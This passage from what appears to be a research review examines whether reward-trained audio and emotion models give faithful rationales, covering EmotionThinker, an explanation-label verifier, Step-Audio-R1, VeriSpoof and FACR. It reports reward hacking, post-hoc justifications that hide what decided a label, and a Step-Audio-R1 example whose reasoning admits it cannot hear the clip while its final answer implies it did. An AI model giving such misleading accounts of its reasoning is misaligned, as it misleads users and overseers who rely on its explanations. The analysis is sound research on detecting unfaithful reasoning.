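| Then imitation of EmotionCoT rationales | 53.9% | 3.78 |
| Then rewards for label and format only | 62.9% | 3.45 |
| Then all rewards, with an untrained reward model | 66.7% | 3.36 |
| Then all rewards, without the trust weight | 67.7% | 3.74 |
| Then all rewards, from the first step | 62.8% | 3.76 |
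| Then all rewards, with reasoning added later | 68.9% | 3.98 |

Rewarding the label alone raised accuracy by about 10 points but hardly changed the reasoning score. Imitating written rationales raised the reasoning score but hardly changed accuracy. Using the untrained reward model gave higher accuracy than rewarding the label alone, but the reasoning score fell below its starting point. Better reasons therefore may not be why the full version's labels are better. The two goals can also conflict. When Wang and colleagues doubled the weight on reasoning from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.5%.

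The highest reasoning score, 3.98, is weak evidence for faithfulness because GPT-4o scored the rationales on the same four criteria as the reward. One criterion, factual alignment, covers acoustic accuracy, and the other three cover how complete, convincing and readable the rationale is. No part of the reward tests whether the rationale argues for the model's own label, whether the label depends on the rationale, or whether the named cue had any effect.

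### Rewarding agreement

Rha and colleagues addressed the agreement between explanations and labels in models that identify emotions in video from the face, voice and subtitles. They had GPT-4.1-mini name the emotion each explanation conveyed, then compared it with the model's own label. The table gives the results for their smaller model on two datasets, MAFW and DFEW.

| Training | Agreement, MAFW | Agreement, DFEW | Label accuracy, MAFW |
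|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human-written explanations | 70.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Then rewards for label and format | 41.0% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Then a reward for the explanation as well | 68.6% | 73.1% | 57.5% |

Training for correct labels made the labels much more accurate, but the explanations matched them much less often. After this training, 59% of explanations on MAFW conveyed a different emotion from the model's label. Some of these mismatches may be minor, because the dataset's 11 categories include similar emotions such as sadness and disappointment.

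The remedy was the Emotional Rationale Verifier, a small text classifier that reads an explanation one sentence at a time and predicts the emotion in each sentence. The explanation reward is

matching sentences / (all sentences − neutral sentences)

Suppose an explanation of a happy clip has five sentences. Two are neutral descriptions of clothing and background, two suggest happiness and one suggests surprise. The reward excludes the neutral sentences, so it is 2 / (5 − 2) ≈ 0.67. For clips labeled "neutral", neutral sentences stay in the count.

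A sentence counts as "matching" if it fits the dataset's label, even when the model chose a different one. If the model labels the happy clip "sad" but its explanation supports "happy", it still gets the full explanation reward, while an explanation that supported "sad" would get none. The reward therefore produces agreement mainly by making both the label and the explanation correct. But agreement also improved when the model's label was wrong. The MAFW figures imply that it rose from about 32% to 59% of those cases, so the model seems to have learned a more general link between explanation and label.

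The verifier receives only text, so the model gets the same reward whether the tone of voice it describes is real or invented. For one clip, R1-Omni's output described the speaker's emotion as hard to determine from the audio. The output of the model trained with the verifier instead cited a gentle tone and high volume as signs of happiness, though that description may or may not be accurate. When 20 people rated how well the explanations reflected the emotion in a few videos, the new model scored slightly higher than R1-Omni (3.52 versus 3.42 out of 5).

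*EMO-R3* (2026) uses a similar reward for images, in which the model has to infer the correct emotion from its own reasoning. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) combines a language model's judgement of the reasoning's logic with a score for its similarity to reference reasoning. The references come from detailed audio captions, so the similarity score encourages the model to mention the right sounds but also to produce reasoning that resembles the reference text.

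### Step-Audio-R1 and reasoning about the sound

*Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2025) focuses on a different fault, which the team calls textual surrogate reasoning. Audio models that reason at length often reason about a transcript or caption instead of the sound. For example, a model might call a song melancholy because the lyrics mention sadness, not because of the minor key and falling melody. The team blames the common practice of training on reasoning examples written by text-only models.

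Their method repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose questions about audio that require attention to features such as timbre, rhythm or pitch, so that a transcript is not enough.
2. Have the current model write several answers whose reasoning refers to acoustic features.
3. Keep the answers whose reasoning mentions such features, is coherent and, where the correct answer is known, reaches it.
4. Train the model on the answers that remain, together with text problems.
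5. Apply reinforcement learning. On audio questions, a correct answer earns 0.8 and the presence of any reasoning earns 0.2.

The first step is the most valuable for faithfulness because it makes the sound necessary. *Audio-R1* (2026) takes this approach further, rewarding only the answer and its format on tasks designed to promote the use of audio evidence. The third step is weaker because it only checks that the reasoning mentions acoustic features. "A falling melody" would pass whether or not the melody falls, so the method encourages acoustic accuracy but doesn't measure it.

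The team offers benchmark scores and examples as evidence that the reasoning became acoustic. The new model averaged 83.6% over five benchmarks, up from 68.3% for the previous model, Step-Audio 2. The largest gain, from 59.1% to 98.7%, was on spoken logic problems, which depend mainly on the words. On the general audio benchmark MMAU, the new model scored 77.7% and the old one 78.0%.

Without the small reward for including reasoning, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500 during training, and accuracy on MMAU was 76.5% instead of 77.7%. The team concludes that the longer text contains meaningful acoustic analysis. But accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with the shorter reasoning, so the model may not have needed much of the longer text.

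The printed examples are mixed. When asked what a speaker's voice revealed about their occupation, the model at first wrote that it could not hear audio and analysed a transcript. After the training, it mentioned a calm tone and steady pace but still relied heavily on technical terms such as "noise parameter". The team presents another example, about the noise behind a speaker, as a demonstration of the model's abilities. In its reasoning, the model states that it can't listen to the clip and guesses that the setting is a street with traffic, partly because the speaker is discussing government. In its final answer, it describes the background sound as "subtle but consistent", so someone who read only that answer would think the model had heard the sound.

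The team also trained the model not to claim that it cannot hear. Such claims fell from 6.76% to 0.02% of answers in a test of 5,000 samples. This is useful if the claims were false, but it could also remove the one sentence that showed the model was guessing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) ties the reward more closely to the recording. It generates separate grading criteria for each clip from the audio and revises them as the model improves. Stock phrases can pass a check for acoustic vocabulary more easily than a check for the pitch or rhythm of a particular clip.

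### Training the decision to follow the rationale

Even an accurate rationale may have no effect on the label. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) trained an audio language model to detect synthetic speech and to base each decision on its rationale. The rationales have fixed fields, such as the noise level, the loudness and the times at which synthetic speech occurs. In the training data, every statement comes from a measurement of the audio the model receives, a record of how the researchers altered it, or a label. The decision comes last and is "fake" if the rationale lists at least one synthetic segment, and "genuine" otherwise.

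Xiao and Dang point out that a model trained on such rationales could still decide from the audio and write a rationale that merely matches the decision. In 20% of the rationale examples, they therefore reversed the statement about synthetic segments and trained the model only on the decision that followed, so it learned to follow the statement without learning to write false ones. In a test with wording not used in training, the decision followed the reversed statement in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without this training.

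An emotion model would be harder to train this way. VeriSpoof's decision almost restates its field about synthetic segments, much as an emotion model can copy the word "sad" from its rationale, but no comparable rule connects vocal cues to emotions. If "low energy" becomes "high energy", the new label could be anger, joy or fear. Once the label depends on the rationale, a false remark about loudness would also produce a wrong label, so this dependence is useful only if the rationale describes the audio accurately. VeriSpoof's statements about noise and level were correct for 88% to 100% of recordings.

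### Restricting what the rationale can name

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FACR, a method for attributing emotion labels to facial cues. Developers could adapt it to voices. The cues are action units, basic facial muscle movements such as raising the cheeks. An image encoder gives each action unit a score from 0 to 1, and a classifier predicts the emotion from those scores alone. Setting one score to zero removes that movement from the classifier's input without changing the others. This isolates a cue much better than editing the pitch of a recording does.

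FACR also needs a graph that lists which action units should affect each emotion. During training, the researchers set one score at a time to zero and measured the change, meaning the emotion's original score minus its new one. The penalties were as follows:

- If the graph links the action unit to the emotion: max(0, γ − s × change)
- If it does not: change²

Here, s is +1 if the movement supports the emotion and −1 if it opposes it, and γ is the smallest acceptable change. The classifier therefore learns to respond to the linked movements and ignore the rest. Huynh and colleagues tested this on a dataset that defines its pain score by six action units. The overlap between those six and the units the model relied on rose from 0.08 to 0.57.

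They then trained a small language model to describe the active movements. When they set an important action unit to zero, the text stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. The model named movements that usually occur together or with a given emotion, just as an audio model might write "low pitch" beside "sad" however the voice sounded.

More training on the same text might not have fixed this, so they constrained the output. If an action unit's score is below one half, the software lowers the probability of naming it, and does so more strongly as the score approaches zero. They also set the emotion in the text to the classifier's prediction, so the two always agree. With these constraints, when they removed an important action unit, the text stopped mentioning it in 62% of cases. When they removed an irrelevant one, the important ones stayed in the text in 64% of cases. The 62% figure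 is limited partly because the text can only drop an action unit that it mentioned before the removal.

The constraint has several drawbacks. On the pain task, the chance that the model ranked a random frame with pain above one without it fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The rationales are templates that list the movements and describe them as characteristic of an emotion. The model also follows whatever graph it receives, including one the researchers had scrambled. With a graph learned from noisy data, only 24% of the action units it relied on were active in the face, compared with 27% without the faithfulness training. With a graph based on established facial prototypes, the figure rose to 59%. An explanation can therefore accurately reflect how the model decides even when the model relies on a wrong theory of emotion.

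A version for voices might score energy, pitch and pace, predict the label from those scores and name only the cues that contributed. But a graph that links sadness to low pitch could build in a stereotype. Laughter and the spoken words would not affect the label unless they were scored too. "Removing" pitch would have to mean resetting it to a baseline, such as the speaker's usual level.

### Better reasons or better justifications

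Most of these rewards depend on how the rationale reads. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the main objection, which is that a reward model given only the generated text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards.

Suppose a model labels a speaker "sad" because of her words, then writes that her voice is tense and angry. Rewarding agreement between the label and the explanation would teach the model to describe a sad voice instead, and rewarding factual accuracy would teach it to report her pitch correctly. Her words would still decide the label, but the explanation would no longer contain the contradiction or the false claim that might have alerted a reader.

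Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found a similar pattern in models that reason about a picture and then rate its quality, a perceptual judgement like labelling an emotion. They rewarded the models only for their ratings, then replaced each model's reasoning about a picture with its reasoning about a different one. The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings on one dataset.

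| Model | With its own reasoning | With reasoning about another picture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion, rewarded for accurate ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7 billion, rewarded for correct rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32 billion, rewarded for accurate ratings | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, the wrong reasoning ruined the ratings. Afterwards, it had little effect on the smaller models' ratings, even though training had made the reasoning more informative. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was given reasoning from the version rewarded for accurate ratings, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. A judge who read only the reasoning would have noticed this improvement, but not that the trained model depended less on its reasoning.

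The swap measures how far wrong text can mislead a model, not whether the model needs the text. Meaningless filler did not lower the correlations, even for the untrained models. The study also did not reward reasoning quality, so it can't show what EmotionThinker's reward does.

#### The developers' reply

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that rewarding only the label encourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well without learning what its developers intended. The model can write plausible but ungrounded reasoning as long as the label is correct. Their reward model grades the facts to discourage this, and the trust weight reduces the influence of attractive rationales when the label is wrong.

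The reply is partly convincing. A model that must describe loudness correctly cannot cite shouting as a reason when the recording is quiet, and it has to represent loudness well enough to report it. Removing the trust weight also lowered the reasoning score from 3.98 to 3.74. But that score measures the quality of the text, and the trust weight compares rationales with whether the labels are correct, not with what produced them. A model that chose its labels from the spoken words but described the voice accurately would still get full marks.

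Developers could instead reward faithfulness, but this has proved difficult. *Why2Speak* (2026) added a reward for answers that depend on the reasoning and found no measurable improvement in faithfulness. One likely reason is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contained. The reward would need a control, such as filler text in place of the reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it. This kept the reasoning and answers consistent, but the models drifted towards shortcuts during training, such as following a caption in the prompt. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), combining rewards for faithfulness and correctness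 caused correctness to stop improving.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more promising option for cue attribution. As *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes it, this method rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered input. For emotion, the second model might read "she sounds sad because her voice is quiet" and predict whether a louder copy would get a different label. Training would reward the rationale only if the prediction was right, so a persuasive remark about loudness would earn nothing if loudness had no effect on the label.

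### A test that could settle the question

Wang and colleagues trained the two models that a direct test requires: one rewarded for the label and format, and one also rewarded for its reasoning. A researcher could compare them as follows:

1. Run the cue-editing test on both models, and compare each cue's effect on the labels with how often the rationales name it.
2. Swap in rationales from other recordings, with the emotion words removed, and count how many labels change. Use filler text as a control.
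3. Repeat the training several times from different random starts. *Why2Speak* found more variation between training runs than between rewards.

The first step tests cue attribution and the second tests dependence. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rha and colleagues nor the StepFun-Audio Team reports a comparison of this kind. If the reasoning reward raises the reasoning score again, the result for cue attribution could be read in this way:

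| Match between named cues and influential cues | Likely effect of the reasoning reward |
|---|---|
| Better | The rationales became more faithful about cues |
| Unchanged | The model learned to write better justifications |
| Worse | The rationales became more convincing and less faithful |

The match has to cover several cues, because EmotionThinker's reward includes a grade for completeness. Suppose that changing the loudness alters the label in 20% of recordings for both models, and that the first model mentions loudness in 15% of those cases and the second in 90%. If the second model also mentions pitch, pace and stress in 90% of its rationales, it has only learned to list everything. Its rationales would rarely omit the cue that changed the label, but a reader could not tell from them which cue it was.
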